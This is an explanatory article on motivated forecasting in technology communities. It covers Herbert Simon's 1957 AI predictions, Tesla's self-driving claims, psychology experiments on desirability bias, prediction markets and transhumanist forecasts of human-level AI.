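# Motivated forecasting in communities that want a technology to arrive

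## What motivated forecasting is and how it differs from other error

A motivated forecast is one shifted by what the forecaster wants to be true or wants others to believe. New technologies attract such forecasts because the people who know enough to predict a technology's arrival often entered the field out of hope for it or earn their living from it. Psychologists study how desire shifts a forecaster's own beliefs, which they call wishful thinking or desirability bias, while sociologists study how forecasts help raise money and win allies. The size of a forecast's error is weak evidence about its cause, because a motivated forecast can still come true and a forecaster with no stake can be wrong by decades.

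Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made one of the best-known failed forecasts in the history of artificial intelligence on November 14, 1957, in a speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the speech, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Computers would also discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

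Simon had some evidence for his forecast. He and Newell, with J. C. Shaw, had written a program that found proofs of theorems. Other researchers had a machine that played fair checkers and several that could play rudimentary chess. He also warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". None of this explains why his forecast was so early.

### Five explanations

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because you want it. It may have affected Simon's forecast, since he had staked years of work on the kind of program he was forecasting. If desire is the cause, then changing the desire without changing the evidence should move the forecast. For example, a researcher who leaves the field should drift towards later dates. People with this bias sincerely believe their forecasts, so it should also appear in their private diaries.

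A field's forecasts can be too early on average even if nobody in it is biased. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that when rational people start from different beliefs and each picks the course of action that looks most likely to succeed, they are more likely to pick one whose chances they have overestimated than one they have underestimated. The same holds for joining a field. Suppose a technology will take 30 years, and outsiders' honest guesses are spread evenly from 10 to 50. If only those who guess under 20 find the work worth joining, the field's average forecast will be 15 years. The sign of this selection effect is that members expected early arrival before they joined. Selection also keeps doubters out. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, quotes Simon on trying to recruit younger psychologists to computer simulation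 as "the wave of the future" at Carnegie Mellon in the 1960s. Most of them, he wrote, "did not become believers", so a poll of the people who did join would have missed them.

A promotional forecast is one stated to attract money, staff or attention, whether or not the speaker believes it. It should change with the audience, and become more cautious in private or where a false statement carries a legal penalty. The mathematician Richard Bellman suspected Simon and Newell of showmanship. His 1958 *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* gave would-be prophets the rule "Never make negative predictions." In their *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell wrote that he had accused them of being "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and set out to answer each part of the charge.

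Tesla is a more recent example. In January 2021 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors he was "highly confident" that the company's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human within the year (Insurance Journal, 2021). In March the California Department of Motor Vehicles asked CJ Moore, a director of the company's driver-assistance software, about the claim. An official wrote in a memo afterwards, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ" (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability*, 2021). Tesla had raised more than $2 billion two years earlier, after Musk made predictions about robotaxis that did not come true. By October 2026 the company was aiming to introduce unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised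 FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026).

Investors and the regulator were told different things, as we would expect if Musk's forecast was promotion. But Moore and Musk may have believed different things, and Tesla also told the regulator that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which describes a sincere mistake. We would need Musk's private forecast to know whether he believed what he said publicly.

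The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects ran late. It occurs even when people have no one to persuade, as when they underestimate how long their tax returns will take. It applies only to one's own projects, so the same person, given the same facts about a stranger's project, should predict a later date. Simon and Newell were partly forecasting their own work, so the planning fallacy could apply to them.

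That leaves honest error based on poor evidence. In 1957 nobody had much experience of how programs that handled small problems would perform on large ones, and an observer with no stake in the outcome might have extrapolated the same way from the same few data points.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability bias | The forecast moves when the forecaster's hopes change and the evidence does not | People who dread the outcome give the same date |
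| Selection effect | Members expected early arrival before joining; people who looked and stayed out expect it later | Forecasts jump earlier after people join |
| Promotional forecast | The date moves later in private, or where a false statement brings a penalty | Private notes and personal bets match the public date |
| Planning fallacy | People are early about their own project and realistic about comparable ones | They are just as early about strangers' projects |
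| Honest error | Neutral people with the same evidence make the same mistake; over many forecasts, misses fall on both sides and shrink with experience | Misses all fall on one side for decades |

Several of these can affect the same forecast, and they are rarely easy to separate in real data. The best-known attempt is Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl's *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), which compared estimated with actual costs in 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects and were 28% higher on average across the whole sample. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest errors would centre on zero and shrink as methods improved, and that optimism would fade as the profession learned. The errors fitted neither pattern, so they concluded that strategic misrepresentation, "i.e., lying", was the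 best explanation.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues make a strong case against honest error. Their case against sincere optimism is weaker, because it assumes that people learn from past overruns, and the planning fallacy is a failure to do that. They also did not rule out a selection effect. Their sample contains only projects that somebody decided to build, and if approvers favour low estimates, the approved projects will tend to be the underestimated ones even when every estimator is honest. They did not claim final proof. For direct evidence they relied on Wachs, who interviewed a small sample of American transit planners and heard in case after case that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

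*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes how planners skew their figures to please the institution proposing a project, and how the institution skews them to win funding. A director can therefore sincerely repeat a subordinate's promotional forecast without knowing that it was skewed. Legal liability does not always prevent misrepresentation. When the company behind the Channel tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus called 10% a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast.

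### Why hope and over-optimism prove little

Enthusiasts often hope for a technology and predict an early date for its arrival, but the hope did not necessarily cause the prediction. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) explains that over-optimism has many causes that involve no desire. A person may underrate the risk of a disease because nobody explained what makes people vulnerable to it. A gambler may overrate a number at roulette because he thinks it is due.

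Even a very strong correlation between people's hopes and their forecasts does not show that the hopes biased the forecasts. Krizan and Windschitl's review *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007) reports that in the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But learning something good about a candidate may lead voters both to like him and to expect him to win, or they may come to like him because they already expect him to win. Similarly, an engineer who sees a convincing prototype has reason to become more hopeful and to predict that the technology will arrive sooner, even if she is not biased. To isolate the effect of desire, researchers have to vary it while keeping the evidence fixed. Experiments of that kind have given mixed results.

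Wanting an outcome can also make it more likely if the forecaster has some control over it. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, which raises her chances. Krizan and Windschitl therefore restrict desirability bias to outcomes the forecaster cannot influence. People who build a technology can influence when it arrives, so some of their optimism may be a fair estimate of the effect of their own effort. This is much less true of investors who only hold a stake.

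Desirability bias is one form of motivated reasoning, the wider tendency to reason towards a conclusion one would like to reach. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a reasonable justification for it. Krizan and Windschitl add that forecasts should be harder to bias than most judgments, since a forecast meets a "moment of truth" when the event happens or fails to. People may even lower their expectations to soften a disappointment. This restraint is probably weak for technology forecasts with horizons of twenty or thirty years, because the forecaster may have retired by then and there is plenty of ambiguous evidence from which to build a justification.

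### How a group holds a forecast in place

People who hope for a technology often share that hope with a group, and belonging to the group can keep them from revising a forecast when the evidence changes, partly because they feel loyal to it. In a survey cited in the 2007 review, 93% of more than 1,000 soccer fans predicted before the match that their own team would win. Some of them surely meant to show support more than to estimate a probability. A technologist who gives the group's usual date may be doing something similar, without any intent to deceive.

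Members who express doubt in public also risk losing friendships, invitations and perhaps a job, and they gain little if they are proved right ten years later. Members hear mostly from one another, so when ten colleagues repeat an argument they all took from one essay, a listener feels they have heard ten pieces of evidence instead of one. Those who lose faith tend to leave, which makes the average forecast among those who remain even earlier.

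How much each of these matters is hard to measure, partly because people's memories of their own doubts are unreliable. The sociologists Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s a leading British company had predicted clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews the field had faltered, and a prominent researcher said he had "never really quite understood why people were so optimistic". He may have kept his doubts to himself at the time, or he may have developed them only in retrospect.

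### Expectations as tools, and the certainty trough

Brown and Michael work in the sociology of expectations, which studies what forecasts do in the present and leaves aside whether they are correct. They write that people use the future to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty". People in a field with no product yet have little else to show investors. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, likewise holds that new fields often rely on visionary claims, and that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the results. One biotechnology researcher told Brown and Michael that, with people seeking money, "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael add that the incentives are lopsided, because entrepreneurs gain at once when a promise lifts the share price, while investors and patients bear most of the harm if it fails.

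*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people who most believe a technology's promises are its committed users, who rely on the results without having seen how they were produced. The people who produce the knowledge have seen experiments go wrong and are fairly uncertain. Uncertainty is also higher among competitors and opponents, who are further from the laboratory than the users. The trough is the dip at the committed users' position on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory.

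Brown and Michael found the pattern in xenotransplantation, except that scientists made confident claims when raising money. They suggest that the same person can produce knowledge as a researcher and use it as an entrepreneur, and may feel no contradiction in moving between the two roles. If they are right, sounding more confident with investors than in the laboratory is not enough to show that a scientist is consciously deceiving anyone.

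The trough also doesn't justify deferring to builders on everything. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that producers and users are hard to tell apart in that field, and that modellers are sometimes less aware of their own models' shortcomings than some users are.

Sceptics and incumbents have motives too. The doubters at the far end of MacKenzie's curve include firms whose established methods a new technology threatens, and people who object to it on moral grounds, as animal advocates did to pig organs. Bellman had introduced dynamic programming, a method for the well-defined problems that Simon wanted operations research to move beyond. The psychologists who resisted Simon's recruiting had careers in an older school. All five explanations can also apply, in reverse, to a forecast that is too late. For example, wanting a technology to fail can bias a forecast, and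 people who expect nothing from a field choose not to work in it.

### Scoring a dated forecast

In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to Simon for a citation to the chess prediction. Simon volunteered in the exchange that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again "for the same reasons" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He was evidently judging them by whether they got the direction right. They look much worse when judged by their dates, so a fair test has to set the scoring criteria in advance.

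That requires a clearly defined event, a deadline and a probability. Simon's prediction that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967 has the first two. His prediction that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs is poorly defined, since someone must decide what counts as a theory. He gave no probabilities.

If forecasters state probabilities, we can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score, a common way to score single forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Simon had put 90% on a computer becoming chess champion by 1967, he would have scored (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.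 A sceptic who put 20% on it would have scored 0.04, and someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

One wrong forecast proves little, since a calibrated forecaster who says 90% should still be wrong one time in ten. Four wrong forecasts can also be weaker evidence than they appear if they rest on the same assumption. Simon's predictions all assumed that problem-solving programs would keep improving quickly, so they were likely to fail together if that assumption was wrong.

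In motivated forecasting, the direction of the misses matters as much as their size, but the Brier score does not record whether a forecaster tends to be early or late. Direction can be measured by applying to time the formula Flyvbjerg and colleagues used for costs, which is actual minus estimated, as a percentage of the estimate. Simon allowed ten years for chess and it took forty, an overrun of 300%. A forecaster whose overruns average near zero may be inaccurate but is not leaning towards early or late dates. If nearly all the overruns are positive, the forecaster is leaning towards early dates, though finding out why requires the signatures in the table.

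## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome raises its forecast

Psychologists have run experiments on desirability bias since the 1950s, mostly with packs of cards. They usually find a strong effect when people predict what will happen, and a weak one or none when they estimate how likely an outcome is.

### The marked-card experiment

Marks ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1951, with children, and Krizan and Windschitl describe it in their 2007 review. She prepared five pairs of card packs. Both packs in a pair had the same share of picture cards, set at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Drawing a picture won the child a point with one pack and lost a point with the other. Marks told the children each pack's share of pictures, and before every draw she asked whether they expected one, meaning "what you really believe will happen". Since the two packs had the same odds, any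 difference between the answers had to come from the points.

In the packs where 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected to draw a picture when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them one. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, the students predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% of the time when it lost them.

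The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that participants had no need to separate what they expected from what they wished, so a child who said "picture" might only be expressing a hope. Later researchers therefore told participants to be accurate, paid them for correct answers, or both.

Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of experiments that varied how much participants wanted an outcome outside their control and measured their forecasts of it. They pooled the results separately for each kind of question.

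| Event and question | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Samples (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of chance, yes-or-no prediction | Odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 | 12 (841) |
| Game of chance, likelihood or confidence | g = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 9 (286) |
| Contest or other realistic event, likelihood | g = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 | 5 (409) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that desire made no difference. A ratio of 2.26 means that if 40% of people predict a marked card when it would cost them money, about 60% predict it when it would win them money. The other measure, g, is the difference between two groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 counts as small. Krizan and Windschitl left Marks's own result out of the pooled figure because it was an extreme outlier and the only one from children.

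The zero in the second row is not very surprising, because someone who knows that half the pack is marked can answer "50%" whatever outcome they want. A yes-or-no prediction about the same pack is equally likely to be right either way, so people can choose the answer they prefer without being less accurate. Tie-breaking of this kind probably explains some of the effect in the first row, and the odds ratio was highest, at 4.26, for packs that were half marked. But it was still 2.55 for packs with only 10% marked cards, where the odds against a marked card are nine to one.

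Rewards for accuracy made little difference. The odds ratio was 2.09 in experiments that used them and 2.31 in those that did not, though Krizan and Windschitl thought there were too few studies to rule out an effect.

Experiments on realistic events have had mixed results. Price assigned people to two arbitrary darts teams, and members of each team rated its chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In Krizan and Windschitl's trivia contest, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, with no bias overall. Klein offered participants a prize if a particular competitor won. This raised their estimates only if they had first learned that the competitor they were judging had won the opening round, so desire seemed to raise estimates only by exaggerating existing evidence. The pooled figure of 0.20 omits two null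 results that lacked the necessary statistics, so the true average is probably somewhat lower.

### Yes-or-no predictions against likelihood judgments

People rarely know the odds outside the laboratory, so Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, tested whether wanting an outcome still biases predictions more than likelihood judgments when people aren't given the odds. They showed 269 students about six minutes of a close college basketball game. Each student was assigned a team by coin flip and won a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by one point. Half the students then said which team would win, and the other half said which team was more likely to win.

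Predicting which team will win and judging which team is more likely to win are logically the same question, and both versions offered the same two answers. But 75% of the students who made a prediction picked their own team, compared with 49% of those who judged likelihood. The difference came almost entirely from students with the white team, which most people thought was in the worse position. Among these students, 74% of those who made a prediction picked white, compared with 31% of those who judged likelihood.

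A second contest, an obstacle race between two athletes, gave a similar pattern, except that likelihood judgments were also biased, though less than predictions. Among 314 students, 82% predicted that their assigned athlete would win, 68% called him more likely to win, and 65% favoured him on a six-point likelihood scale. The difference between formats again came entirely from supporters of the trailing athlete.

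Park and colleagues think a request for a prediction sounds more like an invitation to state a hunch than a question about likelihood does. In a separate survey of 101 people, respondents were slightly more likely to interpret it that way. If this is right, a fan can say "we'll win" while holding a fairly accurate view of the odds, but a listener who hears only the prediction could be misled.

Professionals can show the same gap. Park and colleagues cite a study by Milkov of petroleum industry experts, many of whom predicted that an exploration well would succeed even though they gave it less than a 30% chance. Likewise, an engineer who says a technology "will be here by 2035" may be much less confident when asked for a probability.

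### Strength of evidence and the role of chance

Cards also differ from most real events because the uncertainty about them comes purely from chance. A forecaster of a new technology is uncertain mostly because she lacks information that somebody could in principle obtain. Earlier work by the same Iowa group used trivia questions, where all the uncertainty comes from missing information, and found a desirability bias only on questions that were almost impossibly hard. The group suspected that people use chance as an excuse to guess hopefully.

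In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested whether wanting an outcome makes people more likely to predict it. Most of their six studies used races between toy cars. In the first, 53 students were randomly assigned to a blue or yellow team and earned points towards a snack whenever one of their team's cars won. They handled each pair of cars, predicted the winner and then watched the race. In some pairs the cars looked equally fast, while in others one was visibly better. The cars raced on smooth tracks and on a board whose bumps and posts made the results less predictable.

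Wanting a car to win had a large effect on students' predictions only when the evidence did not clearly favour either car. When the cars looked evenly matched, yellow-team students predicted a yellow win 75% of the time and blue-team students 43%. When the blue car looked faster, the figures were 10% and 2%. When the yellow car looked faster, they were 85% and 83%, a difference that could easily be chance.

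The bumps made no reliable difference, even when the researchers added more of them or hung a sign over the track that read "Opportunity Parkway" or "Hazard Parkway". Windschitl and colleagues then switched to an online game in which 256 people saw two coloured grids for four seconds and predicted which contained more squares of a given colour. The computer counted the whole grid in one version and one randomly chosen section in the other. The bias was slightly larger in the random version. Across all the studies, desire had a large overall effect (1.11 standard deviations), and closer evidence increased it by 0.35. The pooled effect of chance was small and not statistically significant (0.12).

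People's predictions favored the outcome they wanted even when the winner depended almost entirely on facts they could have known. This removes one reason to think desirability bias is peculiar to gambling, which makes the finding relevant to technology. However, the main analyses covered only yes-or-no predictions, the format most open to bias, so they don't show how much participants' beliefs about the odds changed.

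### Football fans over a season

A snack is a weaker motive than a career or a lifelong hope. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience: Desirability and the Persistence of Optimism*, looked for stronger motives among fans of the National Football League, the main American football league. They asked fans to predict every game in each of the 17 weeks of the 2008 season. Their main analysis covers the 386 people who answered in at least 14 weeks.

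Fans predicted the winner and the margin of victory. They earned $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their margins, and the week's best forecaster also received a $50 gift card. The researchers posted everyone's earnings on a website. The conditions for learning were close to ideal, since the results arrived within days and nobody could dispute them.

In the first week, fans picked their favourite team to win 77% of the time. This fell to 63% in midseason and rose to about 70% by the end. They picked other teams about half the time throughout. Massey and colleagues concluded that the fans were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks.

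The fans' predictions about their favourite teams became more closely correlated with the results as the season went on. This is compatible with a constant bias, because a forecaster can be good at telling likely wins from unlikely ones and still overestimate the chances of both. A technologist might likewise become better at judging which of two breakthroughs will come first while continuing to expect both too soon.

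Massey and colleagues could not assign people a favourite team at random, so they tried to rule out other explanations statistically. People were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, and 16 points more likely after the researchers adjusted for the bookmakers' point spread, the actual result, the team's quality and the fan's familiarity with it. Fans were also more optimistic about other teams they liked, and about their own team in weeks when they more strongly wanted it to win. The bias was largest when bookmakers expected a close game. Fans picked their own team about 50% of the time in games where neutral fans picked it 30% of the time, and about 70% of the time in games where neutral fans were evenly split.

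One objection is that a fan may pick her team out of loyalty without believing it will win. Massey and colleagues reply that loyalty would not easily explain a bias that extends to teams a fan merely likes and shrinks when the result is nearly certain. That partly answers the objection, but the students in Park's basketball study also picked their own side far more often than they judged it likelier to win, and Massey's main tests used the same yes-or-no format. The payments were also small, but when Simmons and Massey later offered fans up to $50 for accuracy, the fans were still over-optimistic about their own team, which makes loyalty a less convincing explanation.

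### What paying for accuracy changes

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later day, day 100. Half were randomly assigned to be "Farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and half to be "Bakers", who earned more if it was low. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy. The design didn't rely on existing loyalties, and students predicted a number instead of answering yes or no. Because the roles were random and both groups saw the same charts, their average predictions should have been the same if neither group was biased.

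Farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average, a gap of just under 4% of the range of £4,000 to £16,000. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The figure excludes 13 students who admitted to shading their answers, and including them lowers it to £390. The true difference in belief may have been larger, because a cautious Farmer has a reason to predict a low price as insurance, so that she collects the accuracy bonus if her wheat sells badly.

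Mayraz used the bonus to compare two theories of why people think wishfully. In a theory by Brunnermeier and Parker, people behave as if they were choosing their beliefs, trading the pleasure of looking forward to something good against the cost of being wrong. Applied to the wheat experiment, the theory gives

bias = [η / (1 − η)] × κσ² / α

where η is the weight a person puts on pleasant anticipation, κ is how much her earnings depend on the price, σ² is the variance of her honest forecast and α is the size of the accuracy bonus. Multiplying the bonus by five should cut the bias to a fifth.

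In Mayraz's own theory there is no such bargain. Desire distorts belief automatically, by multiplying the honest probability p(s) of each possible price s by a factor that grows with what the person would earn from it, f(s):

q(s) ∝ p(s) × e^(ψf(s))

Here q(s) is the distorted probability and ψ is the person's degree of optimism. If her honest forecast is a bell curve, the distortion moves the whole curve by ψκσ² towards the price she wants. The bonus does not appear in this formula, so paying more for accuracy should not change the shift.

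Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £2 and £5 in different sessions, and the bias did not fall. The results were inconsistent with the prediction that it would shrink in proportion to the bonus, and consistent with no change. But only 44 students took part in the £5 sessions, so he could easily have missed a modest reduction. Both theories also predict more bias where people are less certain, and he found this. Students who were generally more confident in their predictions were more biased, which counts against the idea that students saw the task as hopeless and simply wrote down the price they wanted.

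Other economists have had trouble reproducing results like this. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate Mayraz's finding and saw apparent pessimism instead. Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. Engelmann and colleagues noticed that nearly all such experiments had offered people something to gain, and suspected that fear of a loss might be a stronger motive.

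In five experiments, 1,714 people briefly saw a pattern and had to say which of two types it was, with a bonus for being right. One type carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock in the next eight seconds or, in later experiments, of losing money. Participants' answers did not affect the shock, so their best strategy was always to report what they saw. But those who wanted to feel safe could persuade themselves that they had seen the harmless pattern.

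People identified the threatening patterns less accurately than the harmless ones, whether the threat was a shock or a loss of money. The gap was wider when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues described the money as either a loss or a gain, and found wishful thinking about losses but pessimism about gains.

The experimenters also raised the accuracy bonus, in some cases by a factor of 200. In the first three experiments, participants took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder, but became neither more accurate nor less biased. In the fourth, participants could look at the pattern for as long as they liked, and higher pay reduced wishful thinking, specifically among those who used the time to become more accurate. Incentives seem to help when they lead people to collect better evidence, and to do little when the evidence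 is fixed. Someone forecasting when a technology will arrive may have few ways to collect better evidence, however large the incentive.

Engelmann and colleagues tested what people thought they had just seen, which is quite different from forecasting the world in twenty years. Their evidence that anxiety causes the bias is also incomplete. More anxious participants were more biased, but larger losses made people more anxious without measurably increasing the bias.

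### How hopeful bets spread to other people

Markets should help correct hopeful forecasts because anyone who spots one can bet against it, but they may help less when people's bets are more hopeful than their beliefs. When Irwin and Snodgrass let participants bet on marked cards, 62% bet more on the outcomes they wanted and 22.5% did the reverse. Krizan and Windschitl point out that these participants need not have misjudged the odds. Some people may dislike betting against themselves.

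*Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert and Bloomfield, 2009) reports two experiments with laboratory financial markets in which trading made wishful thinking worse. A trader who wants a high price buys more heavily than her information justifies. Other traders cannot tell whether she is acting on desire or information, so they assume that she knows something good and raise their own estimates. This can happen even if the original buyer has a fairly accurate view of the odds.

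*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) looked for over-optimism on Manifold, a public prediction platform that uses play money. Anyone can open a market there on a yes-or-no question, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Users often ask about themselves, for example whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. The study compared 6,150 of these personal markets, from 1,660 people, with markets on outside events such as elections and sport. Observers are usually less prone to the planning fallacy than the person making the plan, because they are more inclined to ask how often such plans succeed.

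Even so, the observers on Manifold were too optimistic. Final prices implied that 49.4% of the personal questions would end in "yes", but only 45.0% did. That gap of 4.4 percentage points compares with 0.9 for outside events. The difference between the two kinds of market shrank to 2.2 points when only markets at the same price were compared, and it was 1.9 points for markets opened by the same people. Among personal markets whose outcome was in doubt, with final prices between 20% and 80%, the gap was much larger, at 9.4 points.

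Prices on personal goals were too high within a day of the markets opening, even when the person with the goal never traded. Almost all the markets opened at the default price of 50%. On the first day, observers lowered prices on outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but lowered prices on personal goals by only 0.8 points. The people with the goals made much of the later correction themselves. Their orders accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the true outcome, compared with 9% for people who opened markets on outside events.

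Chen and colleagues considered two explanations. Observers might share the person's hopes. Prices should then be too high for outcomes she wants and too low for those she fears, and her friends should be the most biased. Alternatively, observers might know so little about her that they treat a stated goal as evidence that she will achieve it. In that case, people who know her better should forecast more accurately.

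The results do not settle which explanation is right. The 294 markets that a keyword search identified as naming something unwanted, such as a relapse or an illness, were not overpriced, which fits the idea that observers share the person's hopes. But relapses and illnesses are also fairly rare, so an observer who simply applied the usual rate would push the prices down too. The markets were also not clearly underpriced, as they should have been if observers shared the person's hopes. Observers who had previously traded or commented in the person's markets did no better or worse than strangers. Chen and colleagues count this against shared hope, but it also fits poorly with the other explanation, which predicts that familiarity helps. Previous contact on a website is a poor measure of friendship, and the keyword search found only about half of the unwanted outcomes. To separate the explanations,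 a researcher would have to hold the information fixed and vary how much the observer cares, as Marks did with her cards.

A company's announced launch date resembles these personal goals in some ways. Outsiders see the plan but not the progress, and the people who could correct the forecast are employees of the company.

### Applying the results to technology forecasts

The experiments give some reason to expect more bias in technology forecasts, which have long horizons and little feedback. Students in the toy-car experiment, football fans, and Mayraz's Farmers and Bakers were all more biased when the evidence was less decisive, and evidence about the distant future is rarely decisive. If Mayraz's formula held over long horizons, doubling the standard deviation of someone's unbiased forecast would quadruple her bias. But he tested it only on charts of wheat prices, in sessions of about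 an hour.

Weak feedback probably does not help either, since even weekly results did not eliminate the bias among football fans. It is less clear that a strong identity makes the bias worse. The fans' preference for their own team added 16 to 19 points to its chance of being picked, while students with only a snack at stake differed by 32 points over evenly matched toy cars. The two studies measured different things, so this does not show that identity is harmless, but it does mean that researchers cannot estimate the effect of a lifelong commitment by scaling up the effect of a small prize. No experimenter in these studies randomly assigned people such a commitment.

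Surveys about future technology often ask for a probability or a year. Probabilities are less prone to bias than outright predictions, so there is reason to expect a smaller effect in surveys that ask for them than among the football fans. None of these experiments asked people when something would happen. Mayraz came closest by asking for a number, but his result has not replicated well, so there is no sound way to convert any of these effects into years.

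The experiments also cannot measure the selection effect, because they usually assigned people's preferred outcomes at random. A closer test would give randomly chosen people a lasting financial stake in a technology, show everyone the same evidence, and ask them repeatedly over several years when they expect the technology to arrive.

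## Transhumanist forecasts of human-level AI and longer lives

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, above all ageing and death. Some hope for medicine that repairs the damage of ageing. Others hope to copy their minds into computers ("uploading") and expect a superhuman AI to work out how. They call the arrival of such an AI the singularity. The date matters greatly to people who believe this, because anyone who dies even a year before the technology arrives would miss the chance to live indefinitely.

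Researchers cannot randomly assign people a stake as large as their own survival, but they can check whether its effect on forecasts varies with age, as it should. A 70-year-old cannot wait fifty years for uploading the way a 30-year-old can. If the fear of dying shifts forecasts, older believers should predict earlier dates than younger ones.

### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted their predicted dates against the year each would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched for everyone. Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data, so nobody can check how many people she found or how close the match was.

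Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned Maes's observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 essay on his blog, The Technium. He named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope and thought it applied to other technologies too. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true in the lifetime of the person who made it. Kelly's law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

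The weak form of the claim is only that people expect the technologies they welcome to arrive within their own lifetimes. The strong form, which Maes's plot suggested, is that they expect them shortly before they would otherwise die. The weak form is hard to use as evidence of bias, because a 25-year-old who expects a technology in forty years can fit it without any wishful thinking.

Kelly's own data gave the law modest support. He and a researcher charted all the singularity predictions they could find. In half the cases, short of a majority, the predictor would live to see it, even assuming a generous lifespan of 100 years.

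The Technium also gives an explanation that does not involve hope. Kelly thought change had become so fast that people can no longer picture the world after their own deaths, so they place whatever they can picture within their lifetimes. If he is right, predictions of disasters should fall within the predictor's lifetime as often as predictions of good things, but he did not test this.

### Checking 257 predictions against lifespans

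The largest collection of old AI forecasts comes from the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a person's.

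Few predictors had stated a clear median, so Armstrong read extracts and reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a survey. If someone had given a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. Another reader could have chosen different years for some entries.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates were scattered evenly over the thirty years on each side of that death, about 17% would fall in that range, so there is little sign of the pattern Maes described.

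Sotala also made a count that bears on the weak form. Assuming that everyone lives to 80, he found that 31 of 65 predictions put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 put it later. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, the figures were 19 and 27, so most people in the sample expected to miss it. But his selection method biased the count toward this result. He included people of unknown age if their predicted date was so distant that they would obviously be dead by then, but he had no equivalent way to include people of unknown age who predicted early dates.

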